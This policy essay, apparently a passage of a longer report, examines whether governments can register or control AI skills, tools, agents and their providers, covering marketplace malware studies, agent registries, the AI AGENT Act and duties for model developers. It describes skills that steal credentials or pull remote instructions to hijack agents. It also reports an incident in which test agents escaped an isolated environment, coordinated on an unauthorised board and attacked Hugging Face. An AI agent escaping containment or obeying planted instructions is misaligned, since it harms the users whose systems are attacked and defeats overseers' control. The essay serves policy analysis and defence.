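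Skills are also harder to define technically than gun files. A 3D printer needs a file in a precise format, so officials can define the controlled item by that format. A model can follow the same procedure whether it is written as a numbered list, as a long paragraph or in another language. If a rule covered only files called SKILL.md, an author could avoid it by pasting the text into a prompt. A definition broad enough to cover the prompt would also cover manuals and textbooks, the same problem that worried the judges in Bernstein's case.

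What a skill can do also depends on the system that reads it, as the uneven gains in SkillsBench showed. An official who licensed a skill after testing it with a weak model might have to test it again when a stronger model appeared, even if the skill's text hadn't changed.

A skill does nothing without a model and a harness to run it, and this dependence also helps regulators. Source code needs a compiler, but that is usually a program on the user's own computer that nobody supervises. Many people instead reach an AI model through a company's servers, and the company can refuse a request or close an account without stopping anyone from publishing the skill. A government could therefore regulate what the company allows its model to do, which raises fewer difficulties than licensing an author. This doesn't work for a downloaded model, which, much like a compiler, runs without a company supervising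 its use.

### A professor who went to prison

The strongest evidence that governments can control technical text comes from secret or restricted material. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled technical data without a licence, and took some of the project's documents to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The Sixth Circuit, which had protected Junger's code in 2000, upheld the conviction in 2011.

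The two decisions are consistent. Junger wanted to publish programs he had written to teach the public how computers work. Roth had taken on restricted work with data that weren't public, and prosecutors could identify both the documents and the people who saw them. They also had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. A list of published texts would not have helped prosecutors much with any of this.

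The same law would apply if an engineer put controlled drone data into a skill and sent it to a foreign colleague, regardless of the file format. So export controls can be used against some of the most worrying additions, those containing a weapons laboratory's unpublished procedures, if investigators find out about them.

Licences can't control a skill that somebody assembles from public sources, and such skills can add a great deal of capability. One of the most effective skills in SkillsBench, for analysing hedge funds' holdings, relied on reports that the US government publishes.

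## Can skills, tools and agents be registered themselves?

A registry of base models doesn't cover what people add to them, so an obvious remedy is to register the additions too. Officials could register published skills and tools, the agents that use them, or the companies that provide those agents. Software companies already keep lists of tools and agents for practical reasons, and a bill in the US Senate would create an official list of agent providers.

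### What the public lists check

The MCP Registry is a public list of tool wrappers that follow the Model Context Protocol. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), a publisher adds a wrapper by logging in through GitHub and submitting a file that describes the wrapper and its version. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must also prove control of the domain by adding a piece of text to its settings. If the freight company published its booking wrapper under its own domain, a stranger couldn't publish a fake one under the same name.

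The registry stores the description but not the code, and it relies on the sites that host the code to scan it. An entry is therefore good evidence of who published a wrapper but poor evidence of what it does.

Skill marketplaces check even less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, studied two that gather skills from public code repositories and require no security review. In December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills, they collected 42,447 listings. The repositories for 7,353 of these (17%) had already been deleted.

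Liu and colleagues discarded these listings, along with duplicates, very short skills and skills not in English. They ran the remaining 31,132 through a scanner that searched the code for known patterns and used language-model classifiers to judge the meaning of the text. It flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one of 14 kinds of vulnerability. The most common were ways of sending data to outsiders (13.3%) and of gaining more access than the skill's purpose required (11.8%). The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions.

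The 26.1% applies only to the 31,132 skills, though other researchers sometimes give it as a share of all 42,447. Liu and colleagues used "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code and risky habits, such as failing to specify which version of another program a script needs, so not all of the 26.1% are dangerous. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. That figure may be too low, because marketplaces and users had probably deleted some of the worst skills before the study.

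Skills for testing security had the highest rate, 67.4%, in a smaller sample that over-represented rare vulnerabilities. Many of these skills presumably do what an attacker's tool does because testing security requires it. The Wassenaar countries faced the same overlap when they tried to define intrusion software.

Liu and colleagues compared the scanner's results with skills they had labelled by hand. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% had a vulnerability, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, since 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 is about 27%, but a registrar who relied on the scanner to accept or refuse each skill would make both kinds of error. At the same rates, the scanner would flag about 525,000 of the two million public skills that the SkillsBench team counted. About 70,000 of those would be false alarms, and the scanner would miss nearly 100,000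 vulnerable skills.

### Malicious skills on a marketplace

In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk looked for actual malware in 3,984 skills, using data from 3 February 2026. They read skills that their scanner had flagged on ClawHub, a community marketplace, and confirmed 76 as malicious. Some stole passwords, and others installed hidden ways into the user's computer. They didn't have time to read every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when they published on 5 February.

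Removing a malicious skill doesn't stop its author from publishing more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one party that had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern, and saw malicious skills return under new names or accounts. Identity checks like the MCP Registry's would make this harder. A selective list can also be much safer than an open one. None of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, had a critical problem. But popularity is an unreliable test of safety, because some malicious skills were downloaded many times before they were removed.

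The problem grew during 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a campaign in July collected passwords and other credentials from software developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. Deleting a marketplace entry at that stage stops new downloads but doesn't remove the installed copies.

### Why approval of a text file doesn't last

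A scanner can detect code that resembles known malware, but most of a skill is ordinary language, and the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. "Send a copy of each invoice to this address" is a sensible instruction if the address belongs to the company's accountant, but the file alone may not show whether it does. Models also have no firm boundary between instructions and the material they are working on, so text that a skill fetches from a web page can act as an instruction, and a reviewer would have to check that page too.

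The plugins that developers could use to extend OpenAI's ChatGPT from 2023 to 2024 were much easier to review than skills. Each plugin declared the operations it could perform and ran on its publisher's server, and both people and software checked it before publication. Few developers and users adopted plugins. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the programming knowledge that plugins required and partly to their inability to describe a procedure with many steps. Skills can be written without that knowledge and can describe such procedures, but these changes also removed much of what made plugins easy to review.

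A registrar who approves a skill can record the file's fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from its contents. Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint, so anyone can check whether a copy matches the approved version. But if the author corrects a customs code the following week, the new file no longer matches, and the registrar must review it again or let it through unreviewed. Users usually don't face this choice, because a skill keeps its permissions after they approve it once.

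Some skills can change their behaviour while their files stay the same. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that told agents to check its website regularly for new instructions and download them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned that the site's operator could use this to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users. They found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, depended on outside material that nobody could verify in advance. A marketplace could refuse all such skills. This would be easier than judging what a paragraph of instructions means, but it would also exclude some useful skills.

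Skills that people keep private never reach a marketplace. The freight company's customs page and its hiring skill sit in a folder on its own machines. A register of published skills could list two million files, many of them trivial, and still omit the hiring skill that would make the company a provider under EU law.

### Identifiers and directories for agents

A register of running agents would cover private skills indirectly, because it would list the system that uses them. To be registered, an agent needs an identifier, a name or number that other systems can connect with its actions. Developers have built several ways to attach facts to that identifier.

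Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, an agent's provider publishes a file on the web called an Agent Card, which describes what the agent can do and how other systems should log in. The provider writes this description, so it is only as reliable as the provider. Some of the other designs that Singh and colleagues compare add a digital signature, which shows who issued the description and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is accurate.

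Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory in which a company manages its own agents and sets conditions on what they may access. The freight company's IT department could use such a directory to give the assistant access to the booking system and to revoke that access later. The directory is an inventory, not a registry, and it covers only the agents that somebody has entered. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organisations have agents running without approval, although they give no figure.

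Interest in an official version is growing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives three examples of the legal infrastructure that AI needs. One is registration and identification of agents, and another is the registry of large models that she has advocated since 2023. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a workshop's proposal for an independent registry that would give each agent an identifier linked to a responsible person. Other parties would see the identifier but not the person's name, as with a car's licence plate. The designers wanted it to handle agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

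### When is it still the same agent?

Suppose the freight company registers its assistant in January. By June it has given the assistant a new base model and ten more skills, and the assistant now screens job applicants as well as booking cargo. The January identifier still leads to the freight company, just as a licence plate still leads to a car's owner after a mechanic replaces the engine. The assistant is therefore the same agent for the purposes of a legal claim, but not for deciding whether January's test results still apply.

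*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry for developers that attaches each piece of evidence to one version of an agent. A permanent log records whether a version is active, out of date or withdrawn, and searches take that status into account. This stops people from mistaking an old test for a current one. The registry doesn't run new tests, though, so a new version has no evidence behind it until someone produces some.

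An agent that people extend often could need endless testing. If an agent has 40 skills and their authors revise each one once a year on average, the agent changes more than three times a month. By the formula used earlier for government inventories, an entry renewed once a year would be accurate only about 2.5% of the time. Testing the skills separately also doesn't show how they work together, and ten optional skills allow 1,024 combinations.

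A registrar could take a fingerprint of all the agent's files at once. If it matches the fingerprint from January, the files are the ones that somebody tested in January. That is useful to an investigator, but it leaves a good deal unproved:

- The tested files may be unsafe.
- The agent may have used other files on the day of the incident. Only a trustworthy log can rule that out.
- The developer of a rented model may have updated it, or another company may have changed a tool on its own server, without altering any file in the folder.

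Like any comparison of files, a fingerprint also can't separate a corrected spelling mistake from a new hiring skill.

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it could be even to count agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. The evaluator METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. A list of running agents would have needed hundreds of entries to cover this failure at one company.

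Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Identifiers might have revealed the connection sooner, but software that breaks into a system doesn't have to show one, and nobody had meant these agents to leave the test environment.

### Registering agents as if they were companies

A company keeps its registration number when it replaces its staff and sells different products, which makes company registration an attractive model for something that changes as often as an agent. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration:

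1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
2. Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes. It brings legal protections, to encourage people to register voluntarily.
3. Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee of money to pay claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach takes the incentive from company law, where limited liability caps what owners can lose. Courts could set the protection aside in cases of abuse, as they sometimes do with companies. He expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which could let the system sustain itself without government mandates.

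Others would create new kinds of company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp" that humans own and AI runs, and reports that in May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for automated companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe a plan to test another such entity in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators supervise the trial. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, favours a registry, built on the internet's domain-name system, for public-facing agents. She compares it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which holds public companies to account partly through external audits.

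The main objection to all of these is that registration does not prevent misconduct. Registered companies commit fraud too. Companies are restrained mostly by having assets to lose and directors who can go to prison, and the register helps by showing a court whom to pursue. An agent has nothing to lose unless the people behind it put up money or stay liable themselves.

Blycha and colleagues make a related criticism of current technical protocols, which can show that an agent exists and is authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. They want each registered agent to carry machine-readable rules, linked to a responsible person, that software checks whenever the agent acts. This could constrain what an agent does, but only if the agent cannot bypass the check and somebody has already written the right rule.

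Werbach's bond is a partial answer because somebody loses money when the agent causes harm, but it protects less when the agent gains new tools later. Suppose the freight company posts a $50,000 bond for an assistant that answers questions, and later connects it to a payment system. The assistant could now lose a customer millions of dollars in an afternoon, but the bond is still $50,000. If the owner also has limited liability, the customer may bear the rest of the loss. Whoever sets the bond would have to know about the payment tool, and registration was supposed to provide that information.

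### The AI AGENT Act

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by registering the people who provide agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced such a bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026. It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, such as one that shops on Amazon. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as creating a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry for trusted AI agents.

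The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States to offer an interface through which users' agents can do what the users themselves could do. Before an agent uses the interface, its provider would have to register with the FTC, which could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

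"Provider" includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. If 1% of a platform's 50 million customers did that, the FTC would have 500,000 registrations to evaluate. This is presumably one reason for allowing self-attestation and outside certifiers.

In the draft, the provider registers and the FTC evaluates that registration. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the same draft, describes the FTC as evaluating the agents themselves. This matters for additions because only an evaluation of the agent goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool. An agent that changes once a month could change six times before the FTC finished evaluating it. Neither document requires a provider to register again after a change, though the FTC could write such a rule.

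The draft relies more on duties that apply regardless of what the agent can do. An agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, act with the care of a prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions for the user. It may not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause foreseeable harm. Nobody can waive these duties by contract, and the provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply.

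If a provider added a skill that steered shoppers towards more expensive goods because the sellers paid commission, the provider would break these rules even if no official had seen the skill. One duty also covers certain additions directly. An agent needs the user's express permission to pass the user's authority to another company's agent, so a tool that does this needs that permission too.

Certifiers would publish standards and periodically assess providers against them. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, but the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier could belong to a single provider or platform, or earn most of its revenue from one. A certifier could still earn all its revenue from the industry, for example a third from each of three providers.

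The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the duties. The draft is unclear about how many violations this requires. One clause appears to allow removal after a single violation by an agent, but another attributes an agent's conduct to the provider only if there is a pattern. Fines could be large, because each affected user counts as a separate violation.

Providers would have a good reason to register, because a platform may refuse any agent whose provider hasn't. That is an advantage over most of the registries described so far, which rely on penalties or goodwill. The register would also resemble a licence for that part of the market, since removal would shut a provider out. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. A provider whose agents can get in that way has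 less need to use the official interface or to register.

### Doubts about auditing, and the bill's prospects

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent has been faithful to its user. An agent may choose a poor product because it misunderstood the user or because its provider profits from the sale, and the two can look alike. Goodman argues that agents' explanations of their reasoning are too unreliable to show which reason applied. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

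This is a stronger criticism of auditing an agent's motives than of keeping records. A harness can log which flight an agent bought and at what price without recording why, and an auditor with thousands of such logs could notice that the agent keeps choosing the provider's partners. Goodman also accepts that a law can come before the technology it needs, if the government can advance auditing methods.

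She is less hopeful about the FTC. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the registration requirement may depend on the FTC having more independence than it now has. A president who wanted to punish an AI company could press the FTC to remove it from the register.

The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive one than expected. The user could find out from the register which company to complain to, but the bill doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss.

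Warner is the only sponsor of the AI AGENT Act, which is still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Its prospects are poor. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, blocked a different AI safety bill of Warner's in late September (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). If the Act hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

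### Comparing the three lists

| What officials would list | Number of entries | When an entry changes | Reason to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published skills and tools | About two million public skills in spring 2026, plus tools | Whenever an author edits a file | Reaching users; no reason for private skills |
| Running agents | Unknown, but one incident involved more than 1,200 | Whenever the model, harness, skills or tools change | Access to systems that require an identifier; legal protection under Werbach's plan |
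| Agent providers | Companies and, under the June draft, people who run their own agents | When the name, address or owner changes | Access to large platforms |

Providers are the easiest to register, mainly because the facts in their entries change slowly. The list could still become very long if it included everyone who runs a personal agent, but Congress could exempt them. Skills are the hardest to register officially. Their authors can already reach users through marketplaces with almost no requirements, so a stricter official list would need to offer something extra, such as inclusion in the agents that large companies buy.

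The incentive to register works for agents only where somebody refuses to deal with unregistered ones. A bank or a booking system could refuse, because the agent has to use its service. If an agent works entirely on its owner's files, no outside party can turn it away.

Any of these lists could omit the freight company's private skills, and any directory of agents the company keeps is for its own use. The company would not have to register under the AI AGENT Act either, because its assistant acts for the company rather than for consumers on a large platform.

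## What could be registered or controlled instead?

A government that can't list the freight company's private skills could still impose duties on organisations it can find. It knows roughly who trains the largest models. The companies that run those models hold their customers' accounts and requests, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order knows the address it delivers to. Other proposals regulate what people do with AI, or try to limit the damage when every safeguard fails.

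### Rules for the largest developers

Entity-based regulation applies to a developer because of the kind of organisation it is, regardless of any one model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. By their count, five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

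Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI firms with banks. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, it can do little that would make them more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Regulators therefore approve drugs one by one but supervise many banks as whole organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

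They also distrust thresholds based on training computation. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a legislature would have to decide whether to include those used to produce artificial training data or those from a training run that failed and had to restart. Two states could decide differently and so cover different models.

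Entity-based rules also avoid the question of when a changed system becomes a new one, which caused trouble under the EU's AI Act. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models or systems, and how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. For example, it would have to report a large gain from connecting its assistant to hundreds of new tools.

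Such rules mostly cover additions that the developer makes or discovers. A regulator could require the developer to look for popular skills and test them, but the freight company would have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition is also narrower than their argument. They stress that capabilities now come partly from the software around a model, but the definition counts only spending on developing or training models. A company that spent $2 billion building agents on rented models might not be covered. The wording is only an illustration, and a legislature could add spending on agents.

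Developers might also try to stay below the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such tricks would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They answer that the largest firms would still present unusual risks and so would still be worth supervising. But they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, including the person with the security skill and an older open model.

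California is applying a similar idea to auditors. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed a law that requires a state agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, so registration is in effect a licence. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A second law sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled.

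Like the Illinois audits, these can help with additions only if the auditors ask about them. Registration also leaves auditors dependent on the companies that pay them. Khan (2026) raises this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI plan, and suggests that government staff could do the assessments because there are only about five frontier developers.

### Making developers test with additions

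In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that rules on the developers of the original models will have to cover what other people do to those models. The original developers are few and generally well resourced, and they can act before they release a model. The safety margin that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 is a rule of this kind, but they left its size to the assessors' judgement.

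Goemans and colleagues describe a more practical way to set the margin. Testers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than looking for the most it could ever do. One team might get a week and the best public skills, and another three months, a specialist and a large computing budget. If only the better-equipped team produces something dangerous, the developer learns that ordinary users are probably still some way from doing the same. It also learns to watch for a public skill that could give everyone the specialist's knowledge.

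After release, the developer would monitor agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media, and repeat its tests when somebody found a better technique. No developer could test every public skill, but it could test the few that noticeably raise scores. If one of those skills made a hosted model dangerous, the developer could block that use or restrict the model.

A margin may cover the freight company's customs page, but private skills are harder to anticipate because the developer doesn't know what a specialist might write in a private folder. Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can predict everything users will achieve. They consider forecasts more promising for extra computation, where researchers have found fairly regular patterns, than for tools and other software around a model.

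Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could make developers too restrictive. A developer that is liable for every modification has a reason to prohibit most of them, which would keep useful capabilities from companies testing their own networks as well as from criminals. Regulators could reduce this incentive by limiting the duty to a few severe risks. Williams and colleagues also point out that if the original developer's safeguards fail, a regulator with no power over anyone else may be unable to intervene.

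The duty to test should not depend on what the tests find. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if regulation began only when a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. The argument applies strongly to additions, because a developer that never tests its model with a security skill can truthfully say it has no evidence that the combination is dangerous.

### Duties for some downstream developers

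Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model by retraining it, building software around it or using other techniques. They exclude people who use a model as it is for a particular purpose. The freight company is a borderline case. Its customs page looks like ordinary use, while a custom-built harness with a dozen wrappers looks more like a modification.

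Williams and colleagues propose regulating only the downstream developers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These developers might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities, so that they can add safeguards, or report risks and incidents. The researchers think modifications may be most dangerous when the original model is highly capable or its weights are public. They also distinguish changes that add capabilities from changes that weaken safeguards. A regulator could use these factors to decide which developers to cover.

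Goemans and colleagues would look for companies whose systems are much more capable than the models inside them, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. This is somewhat circular, because someone has to test a system to know how far it exceeds its model. A rule could instead start with facts a company already knows, such as its field, its base model and its number of customers. A company that sells a security agent to thousands of businesses would then have to test its system, but the freight company would not.

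Williams and colleagues compare these duties with aviation, where authorities certify modifications to aircraft. A workshop that wants to fit a different engine to a certified aircraft needs approval, even though another company designed and built the plane. The comparison supports the principle that whoever modifies a product should answer for the modification. But the authorities depend heavily on aircraft being expensive, coming in for inspection and needing physical work to modify, whereas someone can modify an AI system by typing a page of text.

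A workshop also needs to know a good deal about the aircraft it alters. Downstream developers often lack this knowledge about AI models, so the original developer would have to share more. Goemans and colleagues suggest detailed documents that explain what the developer's tests were for and what they could not show.

The main objection is cost. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and compliance costs fall hardest on small ones. In response, Williams and colleagues propose that governments first issue voluntary guidance, then include modifications in any rules for the original developers, monitor downstream developers, and add targeted duties if some of them could still increase risks too much. They also consider clarifying how existing liability law applies to downstream developers. This would not require a registry, since an injured customer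 sues the company that caused the harm.

This order seems sensible for commercial products, whose makers want customers and can't easily hide. It would do little to stop someone who deliberately attaches dangerous skills at home, because that person has no reason to read guidance or report a test result.

### Checks by the companies that run AI models

The freight company sends the text of its skills to the company that hosts its model, and someone who runs a downloaded model on rented hardware has an account with a cloud provider. Goemans and colleagues describe three checks that hosting companies and cloud providers could make.

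An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", establishes who holds the account. Content monitoring covers some of what customers send and receive. Computation monitoring looks for unusual patterns, such as a customer who suddenly runs a model for far longer than before.

Any single signal of misuse produces too many false alarms when serious misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 100 involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other requests would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Suppose the provider also required an unusual pattern of computation, which appeared in half of the misuse and 1% of harmless requests. If the two signals were independent, this would leave about 45 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones.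 Nearly a third of the alarms would then be correct, but more than half of the misuse would go undetected.

Goemans and colleagues also think the checks work best together. For example, a provider might read particular records only after a content alarm and a jump in computation, and only if the use doesn't fit a verified customer's legitimate work.

The amount of computation an agent uses is a poor sign of whether it is using skills, however, because the agents in SkillsBench worked for about as long with skills as without them. A provider could learn more from the text of the request, where it could recognise a known malicious skill by its wording and detect a private skill that no marketplace lists.

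That is also why the privacy objection is serious. The same request may contain the freight company's prices and an applicant's employment history. Goemans and colleagues report that a think tank judged identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. They suggest that a company hosting a model could keep and inspect records only when a very precise filter indicates a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. The company would then not keep or inspect the customs page, though the filter would still have to scan it.

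The privacy problem is greater for rented hardware, because the cloud company normally has no reason to look at what its customers are running. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring content there might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data without exposing them to the machine's owner. They question whether monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially viable even with those advances. Cloud companies would also have to coordinate, because a customer refused by one can go to another.

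Monitoring by the company that hosts a model is much closer to practical. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for a cyber-espionage campaign, and Anthropic disrupted the campaign. The group's additions were private, so a public register would not have included them.

### Controlling uses and physical inputs

A law against fraud, like the EU's ban on fake intimate images, applies whatever skills or tools the offender used. Rules on uses can also cover the hiring skill, by giving applicants rights against an employer whose software treats them unfairly.

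Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because they apply to far more people. Their example is a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As worded, it might have required an employer to write both before advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition of the harm would avoid much of this burden.

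A penalty after the fact is also inadequate for a catastrophe. Some risks come from the model itself, such as an agent that deceives its user, and a rule addressed to the user makes little sense for those risks.

Controls on physical inputs can stop some disasters earlier. A skill might contain instructions for making a dangerous virus, but it can't produce the DNA. A supplier that makes DNA to order can check the sequence against known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening.

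This check works whether the buyer's instructions came from a public skill, a private one or a textbook, but a buyer without federal funding can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A rule for all suppliers would be stronger if other countries adopted similar rules. Screening also needs reliable methods. Under the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, a bill that the House of Representatives discussed on 20 July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would research measurement methods and lead the development of standards, according to the Congressional Record.

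A cyberattack has no comparable bottleneck. The attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which nobody could sensibly ration. Advanced chips are scarce enough to control, but an attacker who runs an existing model with a good skill may need very few of them.

### Preparing for misuse that gets through

Societal resilience means helping communities withstand and recover from harm that other measures fail to prevent. If a hospital installs security updates quickly and keeps separate copies of its records, an attack does less damage, whoever carries it out. This protection doesn't depend on officials knowing about the attacker's capabilities beforehand.

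Ball and Ramakrishnan reach the same conclusion when they discuss the weakest point in their own argument, the possibility that dangerous capabilities spread widely. In that case, they think that massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified and that defenders would need the most capable AI models to protect it. The alternative they consider is strict rules on who may possess and use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

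The UK AI Security Institute's societal resilience programme already studies how people use AI in practice, including whether autonomous agents could cause financial instability. Goemans and colleagues want better ways to share statistics about AI use without exposing individual users, so that governments can decide where to invest.

It is hard to know whether any of this is enough. OpenAI wants governments to ensure that defences improve faster than attacks, but Khan objects that this goal comes with no way to measure it. Khan adds that attackers may improve faster than defenders in parts of biology. Governments can at least fund specific programmes and measure those, for example by how long hospitals take to install a security update. But resilience also shifts the burden from the companies that sell AI to the public that has to prepare for it, so it is a poor substitute for duties on those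 companies.

### The federal proposals of 2026

At the start of June the White House issued an executive order on voluntary checks of frontier AI before release. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint that would make evaluation mandatory for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would test each of these models, and the developer would publish the findings and its response.

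The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan argues this makes the rule weakest when the centre is busiest, and suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes requirements for both models and companies. The evaluation would depend on a model's capabilities, while large frontier developers would also publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits and report critical incidents. Another proposal comes closer to covering capabilities added after deployment. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only after a recognised evaluation, which would have to assess the system as deployed rather than the model in isolation. Adding a hiring skill to an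 agency's chatbot changes the deployed system, but the blueprint doesn't specify whether that would require a new evaluation.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Under the draft, licensed private organisations would audit frontier developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws for three years, and that one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

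The sponsors turned the part about frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the details). It combines a model threshold with company thresholds, a mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested as a possible first step. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels:

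| Developer | What puts it in this group | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an annual audit; join a public registry |
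| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment |

Like New York's register, this one would list only developers, and the government would learn nothing from it about customers' skills. A company that builds a powerful agent on a rented model would be in none of the three groups, however much it spent, because it has never trained a frontier model.

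The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers some of what developers add to their own models. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives "adding a new feature" as an example. Introducing support for skills could count as such a feature. The developer might then have to publish one report about it, while customers could write thousands of skills without any further report. The clause's effect would depend on criteria that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write.

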